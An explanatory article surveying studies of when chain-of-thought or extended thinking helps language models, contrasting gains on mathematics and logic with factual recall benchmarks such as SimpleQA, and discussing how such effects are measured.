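# When Extended Thinking Helps Language Models and When It Hurts: Reasoning Tasks and Factual Questions

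## What slow thinking is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. When someone asks it a question, it can answer at once or first write out its working, sometimes thousands of words long. Writing out the working first is called extended thinking or slow thinking, among other names. It takes more time and money, which is usually worthwhile for mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether it helps with questions that leave nothing to work out, such as the year of an award, and some have found that it makes answers worse.

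### Tokens, weights and written steps

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 1854, which a model may write as two tokens, "185" and "4". A direct answer contains only those two tokens. A chain of thought is longer and includes other text, such as the statement that 1856 minus 2 equals 1854.

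The model chooses each token by running the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each a stage of arithmetic. One such run is called a forward pass. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and the larger Qwen-2.5-32B has 64, and both use the same number of layers however hard the question is. But every token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. Without written steps, all the computation has to happen in a single pass, according to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026).

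The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights or parameters, are set during training. What the model can state about the world without looking it up comes from these parameters, so it is called parametric knowledge. A closed-book question tests this knowledge by not letting the model search or consult documents. A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They call storing a fact "encoding" and producing it "recall".

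"Slow thinking" covers both the chains of thought that models are prompted to write and those they are trained to write. Prompting came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems, with their working, before the question, and large models imitated the format. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought by default because their developers trained them to, usually with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to Pan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs*, the reward may depend on the final answer or on the quality of the steps, and OpenAI's o1 set the pattern that later models followed.

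### A sum and a fact

In the best-known example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt included a solved problem with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the same solved problem also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

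The second step in that example needs the result of the first, and the chain of thought put that result where the next pass could use it. Written steps can also make up for things the model never learned. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a model that has seen only one-digit multiplications, multiplications by ten and additions. The model can still work out 4 × 23 in steps: 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 10 = 80, 4 × 3 = 12 and 80 + 12 = 92. To answer directly, it would also have had to learn a larger multiplication table.

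Not all arithmetic needs this help. The survey of barriers lists multi-digit addition among the things a model of fixed depth cannot do, yet when Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, the models added very well with little or no thinking. Multiplication and division were another matter. Without thinking, no model scored above 60 percent on a measure of how many digits come out right before the first error. With thinking, scores rose, at a price of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. (The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check what the commercial ones did.)

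In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a factual question: in what year did the National Inventors Hall of Fame induct Mary Engle Pennington? The model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. The chain of thought restated the question and described a plan to search the web, which the model could not do, but it did not derive the date.

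This is a single-hop question, meaning it needs only one fact, so it is unclear how thinking helped. No calculation gives the year, and no easier fact implies it. The result could also be luck, since the two answers are only a year apart and the example was hand-picked. The benefit of thinking is easier to explain for multi-hop questions. To say which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, a model has to find the year and then the album, and writing down the year clearly helps.

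### Where "fast" and "slow" come from

The vocabulary of fast and slow thinking comes from dual-process psychology. Pan and colleagues take it from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in which System 1 is quick, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is deliberate and effortful and often corrects System 1's errors. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) cites Evans (1984) and Kahneman (2003) for the same distinction.

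The distinction between fast and slow thinking is only a loose analogy for language models. The same network, with the same weights, produces both the quick answer and the long chain of thought one token at a time. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, take the analogy further than most. They assume that a model retrieves a first answer from memory and then adjusts it by reasoning. If so, subtracting fast accuracy from slow accuracy isolates the effect of the reasoning. The subtraction is useful even if this assumption is wrong. But in their printed example of slow thinking, the model starts by analysing the problem and doesn't write down a first answer. They also acknowledge that their method is simplified and may not capture what happens inside the model.

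### Three comparisons

Studies of slow thinking compare it with different things, and a good deal of the apparent disagreement between them starts here.

The oldest method compares a prompt that asks for a chain of thought with one that asks for a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues used instructions such as "think step by step" for a chain of thought and "immediately generate the answer" for a direct answer. For direct answers, Yang and colleagues told models to output exactly one letter, A to D. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, also capped the length at 32 tokens for most direct answers and 2,048 for a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 23.1 to 91.1 percent on 800 school-level word problems, and from 74.1 to 78.7 percent on 800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects. The reasoning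 gain is the difference between the two accuracies on the same questions, here 68.0 and 4.6 percentage points. It is a net figure, because thinking corrects some wrong answers and changes some right answers to wrong ones.

Two things can distort this comparison. First, a model may reason before giving its supposedly direct answer, so Sprague and colleagues checked how early in the output the answer appeared. Second, a chain of thought uses far more computation than a direct answer, so a small gain may not show that the reasoning helped. The researchers point out that a fairer test would let the direct method use as much computation, for instance by pooling the answers to several prompts.

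A second comparison is between the same model with thinking switched on and off, using a model trained to work in both modes. Gekhman and colleagues did this with two Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model's stored facts are the same in both modes. If researchers instead compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from, the weights differ, and a change in accuracy could come from the training rather than the thinking. However, a model may have had more practice with thinking on, and would then do better in that mode whatever it wrote. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues left thinking on but replaced the chain of thought with one short meaningless phrase.

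The third comparison leaves thinking on throughout and varies the amount. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, did this with 14 reasoning models, using whichever control each model offered:

- Reasoning effort is a coarse setting, typically low, medium or high.
- A thinking budget is a target or limit in tokens. They gave the Gemini models between 256 and 2,048.
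- Budget forcing works on models that have neither control. Whenever the model is about to stop thinking, the experimenter's software adds the word "Wait" and the model carries on. They did this up to 12 times per question.

At the low end of such a scale, 256 tokens, the Gemini models often ran out of tokens before finishing, so part of the apparent benefit of longer thinking comes from letting the models finish.

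A model can therefore benefit from thinking without benefiting from more of it. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on FRAMES, a set of mostly multi-hop questions, without access to any documents. It got 14.6 percent right at the minimal setting, where it wrote no thinking tokens, and 64.9 percent at low effort. Medium effort added 3 to 5 points, and high effort added nothing more, though it more than doubled the amount of thinking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1 percent with no thinking to 41.4 percent at low effort. The paper's title is about scaling thinking up, so it is not evidence that thinking itself is useless for factual questions. Zhao and colleagues make the same point in a footnote.

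Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested a variant that fits neither question. They added "think step-by-step" to prompts for models that already think by default. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 and 1.3 points on two closed-book tests, while the models they tested gained nothing on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gains are small, but they suggest that reasoning models' default thinking is not the best they can produce on factual questions.

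### Right, wrong and unanswered

Some of GPT-5's jump on FRAMES has a dull explanation. At the minimal setting it declined to answer 75 percent of the questions, and a model that declines cannot be right. Zhao and colleagues had told it, like most of the models, to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They therefore sort responses into three groups. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination ratio is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. The rest are abstentions, where it declines, and the three shares add up to 100 percent. (Some other tests publish a "hallucination rate" with a different denominator, so the figures are not interchangeable.)

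Accuracy alone can miss most of the effect of thinking. On SimpleQA, turning thinking on barely changed the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B, which went from 3.8 to 3.3 percent. But its hallucination ratio fell from 77.1 to 30.0 percent, because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions, up from fewer than a fifth. Whether this counts as help depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

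Gekhman and colleagues use another measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Models choose tokens partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model asked for a year gives the right one 5 percent of the time. This is its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, on that question. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If thinking only raised the rate of right answers to 20 percent, the gain would be large at k = 1 but almost zero at k = 100. A gap that remains at k = 100 suggests that thinking sometimes produces the right answer to questions that the model almost never gets right when answering directly.

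Pass@k therefore measures whether a model can produce the correct answer in k attempts, not how far to trust any one answer. Someone who asks once gets one answer, and pass@100 doesn't show which of the hundred to believe. Varied guessing also raises pass@k when there are few possible answers, as with years. Gekhman and colleagues drew half of their questions from types with a large range of possible answers, which limits that effect for those questions.

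### Three views

Sprague and colleagues argue that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics, logic and other tasks that are essentially symbol manipulation, and that answering directly works about as well elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues argue that thinking cannot supply a fact the model does not contain. When a question depends on such a fact, more thinking mostly changes how often the model attempts an answer.

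Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. argue that models store many facts they fail to produce when asked directly, and that thinking helps them recall some of these facts even when the question needs no reasoning.

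## Which tests separate knowledge from reasoning

To choose between these views, researchers need some questions that require only knowledge and others that require only reasoning. Most exam questions require both. For example, a physics question might give a gas's starting temperature and its pressure and volume before and after compression, then ask for the new temperature. A model has to recall the gas law and then do the arithmetic. If its score rises with thinking, either its recall or its arithmetic could have improved.

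The answer format also makes it harder to separate knowledge from reasoning. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model only has to recognise it, and can also rule out options or guess. The model has to produce the answer itself when the question is open. The model that couldn't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk might well have picked Oasis from a list of four.

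### Exams that mix the two

MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question instead of four, and GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) classes all three as knowledge tests on which it is hard to tell reasoning from recall.

The mix of knowledge and reasoning varies by subject, and not always as the subject's name suggests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses an MMLU question on logical fallacies as an example of memorisation, because a reader who has never met the name of the fallacy can't work it out from the question. In MMLU's mathematics subjects, the answers depend mostly on calculation. So a gain of 4.6 points across the whole exam, like the one Kurtulush measured, could combine a large gain in mathematics with no gain in history.

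### Tests of single facts

The purest recall tests consist of short open questions about obscure facts. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), contains 4,326 of them. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should never change, and two people had to arrive at it independently. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty, mostly because they are ambiguous or because reputable sources disagree.

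Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found other problems, such as 119 questions asking when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and balanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions. A language model labeled 3.7 percent of these as needing reasoning and 7.3 percent as needing several steps. Some questions have both labels, and 903 have neither. Gekhman and colleagues count those 903 as single-hop.

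The labels are rough. The classifier marked a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, as multi-step but not as reasoning, although Haas and colleagues give the difference between two dates as their example of reasoning. It marked another question as reasoning that seems to need only one fact, the name of the famous drummer who opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California.

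By a rough count, 97 of the questions are more complex. If thinking turned all of them from wrong to right, accuracy would rise by only 9.7 points. GPT-5 gained 21.3 points on the original SimpleQA when it went from no thinking to low effort. If the original has a similar mix of questions, more than half of that gain came from single-hop questions.

EntityQuestions is more uniform because its questions are made by putting different names into fixed templates, such as "Where was [name] born?" Gekhman and colleagues used 250 questions from each of four templates. The wording is simple, so a model that gets a question wrong has probably failed to recall the fact rather than misunderstood the question. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.7 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20.6 percent on SimpleQA Verified.

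*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that reflect what people look up, such as "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Each question targets one fact, and the answer must appear in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training data. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to mean that the fact was missing from the training data. The model may still have failed to encode it, so Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to test encoding and recall separately.

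### What choosing hard questions does

All of these recall tests except EntityQuestions were built by selecting questions that models got wrong. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was incorrect. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that all five of the open-weight models they tried got wrong. This selection keeps the tests from becoming too easy too soon, but it also changes what they can show about thinking.

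Suppose thinking corrects 10 percent of a model's wrong direct answers and overturns 10 percent of its right ones. On 1,000 hard questions, the model gets 300 right when answering directly. Thinking loses 30 of those and gains 70 others, so accuracy rises by 4 points. On 1,000 easy questions, the model gets 900 right directly. With the same rates, thinking loses 90 and gains 10, so accuracy falls by 8 points. A good result on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence that thinking won't lower accuracy on facts a model usually gets right, which are probably most of the facts people ask about.

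A smaller problem arises when researchers reuse the answers they used to select the questions. A model would get some of the questions it missed right on a second attempt, with or without thinking. Researchers can avoid this by collecting fresh direct answers.

### Several facts at once

FACTS Search, a companion to FACTS Parametric, includes multi-hop questions like those in FRAMES. In one, the model must name the first film released among those written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). In another, it must identify three boxers from the 1960 Olympics from descriptions and add their birth years (5821). A model can fail the second by misidentifying a boxer, failing to recall a birth year or adding wrongly.

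Errors compound on such questions. If a model recalls each of three facts with a probability of 0.8, independently, it recalls all three 51 percent of the time. At 0.9, it recalls all three 73 percent of the time. Thinking that improved the recall of single facts by 10 points would raise the final score by 22 points, even if the model's arithmetic did not improve. Thinking could also help by keeping the steps in order, without improving recall. A large gain on FRAMES, such as GPT-5's 50 points, is compatible with any of the three views.

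### Tests that need little knowledge

KOR-Bench instead gives the model a rule it is unlikely to have seen and tests whether it can apply it. In a made-up example, the rule defines a ◇ b as 3a + b, and the model must compute 4 ◇ 5, which is 17. The benchmark has 125 rules with ten questions each. Some rules are uncommon ciphers with altered substitution tables. Others describe the world of a film or game in which the right answer differs from the real-world one, so a model that relies on what it already knows gets it wrong. As a check, Ma and colleagues also posed the questions without the rules, and the models often failed.

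The test doesn't remove knowledge entirely, since a model still has to know what multiplication is. But knowledge of the world is of little use. These are the percentages that GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got right in 2024:

| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (new symbols) | 86.0 | 88.8 |
| Logic | 52.4 | 63.2 |
| Cipher | 42.8 | 82.8 |
| Puzzle | 16.8 | 36.8 |
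| Counterfactual (fictional worlds) | 92.0 | 92.8 |

The two models have different weights, and Ma and colleagues note that larger models often wrote out their steps without being asked, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Still, the gap between the models is very large for ciphers, which take many exact steps, and almost zero for fictional worlds, which mostly require careful reading. A question that needs little knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily benefit from long thinking.

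Ma and colleagues also found that KOR-Bench scores correlate particularly well with scores on MMLU-Pro, which they had classed as a knowledge test. MMLU-Pro may involve more reasoning than they assumed, but the correlation could also arise because strong models tend to do well on everything.

*Everything in Moderation* (2026) lists RuleArena as a more recent test of the same skill. RuleArena takes its rules from airline policies, tax codes and NBA regulations. These are more realistic than invented rules, but they separate knowledge from reasoning less well because a model may already know some of them.

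Stored knowledge can affect the result even when the prompt contains every fact the model needs. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 questions on each of 100 Wikipedia introductions, such as the one for the Apollo program. They made ten versions of each text with invented names and altered numbers, keeping the logic the same. When the answer depended on the replaced details, all nine models did worse at reasoning about the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 points. The models rarely gave the answer that was true of the original text, so they weren't simply reciting memorized answers.

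This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because GPT-OSS-20B also lost 7.0 points on questions that only required it to find something stated in the text. Models seem to find unfamiliar material harder to use, whether or not they have to reason about it.

### Sorting questions by whether thinking pays

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides questions into those that shouldn't need thinking and those that should. It doesn't try to separate knowledge from reasoning. The easy half has 133 simple mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 domains. One question asks how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The hard half has problems from two mathematics competitions and 11 kinds of reasoning task, such as finding the shortest path through a maze.

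Aggarwal and colleagues used model results to choose questions for the easy and hard halves of their test. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the general questions in the easy half, and the researchers kept one only if the same model then gave the matching answer eight times out of eight. They kept a hard task only if Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the far larger Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 points. As these filters would lead one to expect, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.0 to 47.7 percent on the hard half but only from 95.9 to 98.1 percent on the easy half, where there was almost no room for improvement. All four models in the main table that were run in both modes did slightly better on the easy half with thinking, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe it as useless there.

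The easy half measures wasted thinking well. Qwen3-8B answered 98.1 percent of the questions correctly but scored 16.3, because it used an average of 1,588 thinking tokens per question. A correct answer earns full credit if the model used no thinking tokens, 0.6 if it used 400, and nothing if it used 1,000 or more.

A long chain of thought is also poor evidence that a question required reasoning, because models are poor judges of how much thinking a question needs. They wrote more for engineering questions than for history questions, with no sign that the extra thinking brought larger gains. They also wrote more when the answer was a number, even if the number was a simple fact. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened their thinking by about 42 tokens.

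### Tests that are now too easy

TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two older sets of factual questions, were already too easy for leading models when Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA in 2024. Before the end of 2025, leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU and on Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. The best models of late 2026 have saturated these exams, along with AIME (an American mathematics competition) and the older MATH problems. These tests can still show where extended thinking overturns a correct answer, but they leave little room for it to raise scores.

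The recall tests have stayed difficult for longer. In September 2025 the best model on SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3 percent right. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent on FACTS Parametric, 13 points ahead of the next model. Newer models probably score higher. With web search on, models were already nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified, so it tests knowledge only when search is off.

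### When "off" still means thinking

A comparison also needs direct answers that contain no reasoning. Many researchers get direct answers by switching thinking off in a hybrid model, one trained to work in both modes. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined three small Qwen3 models' responses to MATH, AIME and GPQA questions in this "no-think" mode. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, classified 92 to 100 percent of the responses as containing reasoning. The thinking section was empty, but the models worked through the problem in the visible answer.

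On AIME, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 24 percent with thinking off to 63 percent with thinking on. The model still wrote about 4,100 tokens per problem with thinking off, compared with 11,400 with it on, so the 39-point gain is the advantage of long reasoning over shorter reasoning. The gain over answering with no written reasoning is probably larger, which means an on/off comparison can understate the effect of thinking.

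The leak may come partly from the instructions. The one prompt that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to "reason step by step", so reasoning in the visible answer is what the prompt asks for. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their example of a non-reasoning model, averaged 703 tokens on MATH problems, far more than a bare answer needs. OptimalThinkingBench has the same problem. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote 2,223 tokens per question on the hard half. The leak may be smaller on short factual questions because there is less to work out, but Wang and colleagues didn't test any.

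### What a clean test needs

A test of what extended thinking adds should compare the same model weights with and without it. Wei and colleagues measured a 4.5-point lead for o1-preview over GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but that lead doesn't isolate the effect of thinking because the two models have different weights.

The prompt should be the same too, because wording alone can change direct answers. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer before any reasoning and then justify the answer. Accuracy rose in 24 of 30 comparisons on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-8B went from 27.5 to 37.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a larger gain than many reported for thinking. With a hybrid model, researchers can keep the same prompt and change only the mode. If that prompt also demands a bare answer, such as the single letter that Yang and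 colleagues required, the model can't write out any reasoning when thinking is off.

Both modes then have to answer the same questions. The reasoning gain is a net figure, wrong answers corrected minus right answers lost, so researchers have to compare the answers one by one. Some answers will change by chance. Sampling each question several times without thinking would show how many, and only changes beyond that number count as an effect of thinking.

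Researchers should report wrong answers and abstentions as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect of thinking on Qwen3-8B.

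## The case that thinking helps mainly with calculation and logic

The claim that thinking helps mainly with mathematics and logic comes from a 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues. Reasoning models were not yet common, and they studied chains of thought that models wrote when prompted to. Many people at the time believed that a chain of thought improved almost any kind of reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system. For example, 12 × 4 is symbolic because it can be solved with arithmetic. One question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and no such system exists for it. Some tasks, such as the murder mysteries in a test called MuSR, fall in between. The rule that the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and the opportunity is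 logical, but a model needs common sense to work out from the story who had a motive.

### Results from 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues first analyzed published results. They screened all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and kept the 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. When a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories without looking at the models' results.

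On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

The researchers looked closely at the ten papers with the largest gains outside the three categories, and they argue that several of these exceptions involve symbolic reasoning after all. One task involves navigation, but solving it means counting steps. This is plausible, but they looked for hidden symbolic steps only where they had already seen a gain, which makes the pattern look neater than it is. They concede that some exceptions don't fit this explanation, such as a task in which models rate dialogues.

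### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Category | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

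The largest gains came on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH. Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.9 points on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B gained 41.6 on MATH, and the full results include somewhat larger gains. On reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the 8B model gained 2.2 points and the 70B model lost 2.6.

The "knowledge" category consists of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and two sets of school science questions, all multiple-choice, so it is not a test of recall. In the survey of papers, the tasks labeled "encyclopedic knowledge" usually came with documents to consult. The study therefore provides little evidence about short closed-book questions like those in SimpleQA.

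### The equals sign

The gain of 4.2 points on knowledge tests seems to conflict with the theory. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the gain was statistically significant in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and test. To find its source, Sprague and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which answers a chain of thought would correct. Checking only for an equals sign in the question or the model's response worked as well as the whole classifier.

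GPT-4o, for example, gained 4.2 points on MMLU. Questions with an equals sign, which made up 10.3 percent of the total, contributed 2.4 of those points, and the rest contributed 1.8. That is a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the others.

The study's best-known figure is that as much as 95 percent of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. Kurtulush repeats it without the "as much as", but the share varied widely between models, and 95 percent is near the top of the range. The share was 94 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 58 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Llama 2 7B, with a median of about 62 percent. On MMLU-Pro, where equals signs are about four times as common, it was at least 79 percent for 13 of the 14 models. The gain therefore came largely, but not entirely, from calculation.

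Users also can't rely on this test to decide in advance when to turn thinking on, because the equals sign may appear only in the chain of thought.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves planning, which means turning the story into equations, and execution, which means solving them. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

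To see which stage benefits, Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a Python program or, for logic problems, as a set of formal statements. In one condition the model then gave its answer at once. In another it worked through the plan in writing. In a third, the researchers handed the plan to a symbolic solver, meaning a program that executes it exactly. GPT-4o mini got these percentages right:

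| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then solver | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

GSM8K-Hard uses the problems from GSM8K but with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO are logic tests, and the ContextHub column shows results on that test's simplest deductive problems.

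In mathematics, the plan alone helped very little, even though it added a good deal of text before the answer. Accuracy jumped only when the model also wrote out the working, so the benefit doesn't come from just any text. On ContextHub, though, the plan alone brought most of the gain that a chain of thought did.

The solver did far better than written steps on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. But the solver had no advantage on ordinary GSM8K, where the numbers are easy, and it did worse on FOLIO. A quarter of GPT-4o mini's formal statements for FOLIO failed to run, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses. A solver executes a plan without mistakes, but it can't run one that contains a syntax error, whereas a model working in ordinary language might get past the error.

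### Matching the computation

Even the difference of 0.7 points outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic may overstate the benefit of thinking, because the direct answers took much less computation. For that reason, Sprague and colleagues don't count it as a win for thinking. They call for a fairer test that equalizes computation, but they didn't run one. Such a test would presumably shrink the gains in mathematics too, although combining several direct answers is unlikely to close a gap of 60 points.

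Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested a bigger model as another use of the extra computation. They had a large model answer the same prompts with thinking on and off, then trained small models on one set of responses or the other. Between models of equal size, thinking helped well beyond mathematics. On open-ended general tasks, which included reading comprehension, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on thinking scored 74.2, compared with 66.1 for the one trained without it. On open-ended mathematics, the scores were 74.7 and 53.6.

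Most of this advantage disappeared when the models used equal amounts of computation. On general multiple-choice tasks, a direct-answer model with 7 billion parameters matched a thinking model with 3 billion and took a fifth of the computation to train. This supports the suspicion that computation accounts for much of the gain on non-symbolic tasks. The test differs somewhat from the one Sprague and colleagues had in mind, because it compares models with different weights.

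Boizard and colleagues also report that the answer format predicts whether thinking is worth the extra computation better than the subject does. Open-ended questions benefited, while multiple-choice questions mostly did not. Sprague and colleagues had earlier found that format made little difference. However, Boizard and colleagues' open-ended and multiple-choice tests for law, physics and code contained different questions, so format was not the only difference between them.

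### Little gain is weaker than harm

Although an average gain close to zero doesn't show that thinking makes answers worse, some models in the 2024 tests did lose accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9 to 68.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 89.8 to 84.6 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Much of this loss may be due to formatting. With a chain of thought, the share of responses in which the scoring software found no answer rose from 1.1 to 8.6 percent for the Llama model and from 0.1 to 4.6 percent for the Gemini model. Formatting doesn't explain other losses, such as Qwen 2 72B's drop from 69.0 to 56.3 percent on MuSiQue, a multi-hop test, where the software could read every answer.

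Kurtulush tested directly whether a chain of thought can do harm. The study's preregistered hypotheses, recorded when only part of the data had been collected, were that a chain of thought would bring large gains on GSM8K and MATH, and would have no effect or lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. The three models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions but not to think at length. They gained 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where there were no significant losses.

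Qwen-2.5-7B's gain of zero on ARC-Challenge is a net figure: a chain of thought corrected 39 of its answers and overturned another 39.

The only significant loss was in programming, where Qwen-2.5-7B lost 28.7 points on the HumanEval test. On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.1 points and Qwen-2.5-32B gained 23.2. Programming is highly symbolic, so the distinction between symbolic and non-symbolic tasks doesn't predict this loss.

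Kurtulush attributes the benefit to serial depth, the number of steps that each need the result of the one before. Within a test, direct answers became less accurate as this number rose, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed roughly level. This improves on the original account, because a one-step symbolic problem shouldn't need written working. But it's hard to say what kind of computation a real exam question requires. When Kurtulush had another language model label the questions, its agreement with the study's own labels was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the target was 0.7. A theoretical paper, *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026), argues instead that a chain of thought helps when each step applies the same rule.

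### Repeating the tests on reasoning models

Kurtulush left out models trained to think. Sprague and colleagues excluded models fine-tuned on chains of thought from their survey of papers, and suggested that such training might be needed to extend the benefit to other tasks.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, came closest to testing that suggestion. They mainly used datasets on which the 2024 study had found little or no gain, and they compared the answer a model gave before any thinking with the one it gave afterwards. Here are the gains in percentage points for one instruction-tuned model and two reasoning models of about the same size:

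| Test | Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-tuned) | Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | −5 | +3 | +5 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | −2 | +6 | +6 |
| StrategyQA | +9 | +7 | +8 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| MuSR team allocation | −2 | +17 | +14 |
| GPQA | +11 | +21 | +24 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | +2 | +57 | +53 |

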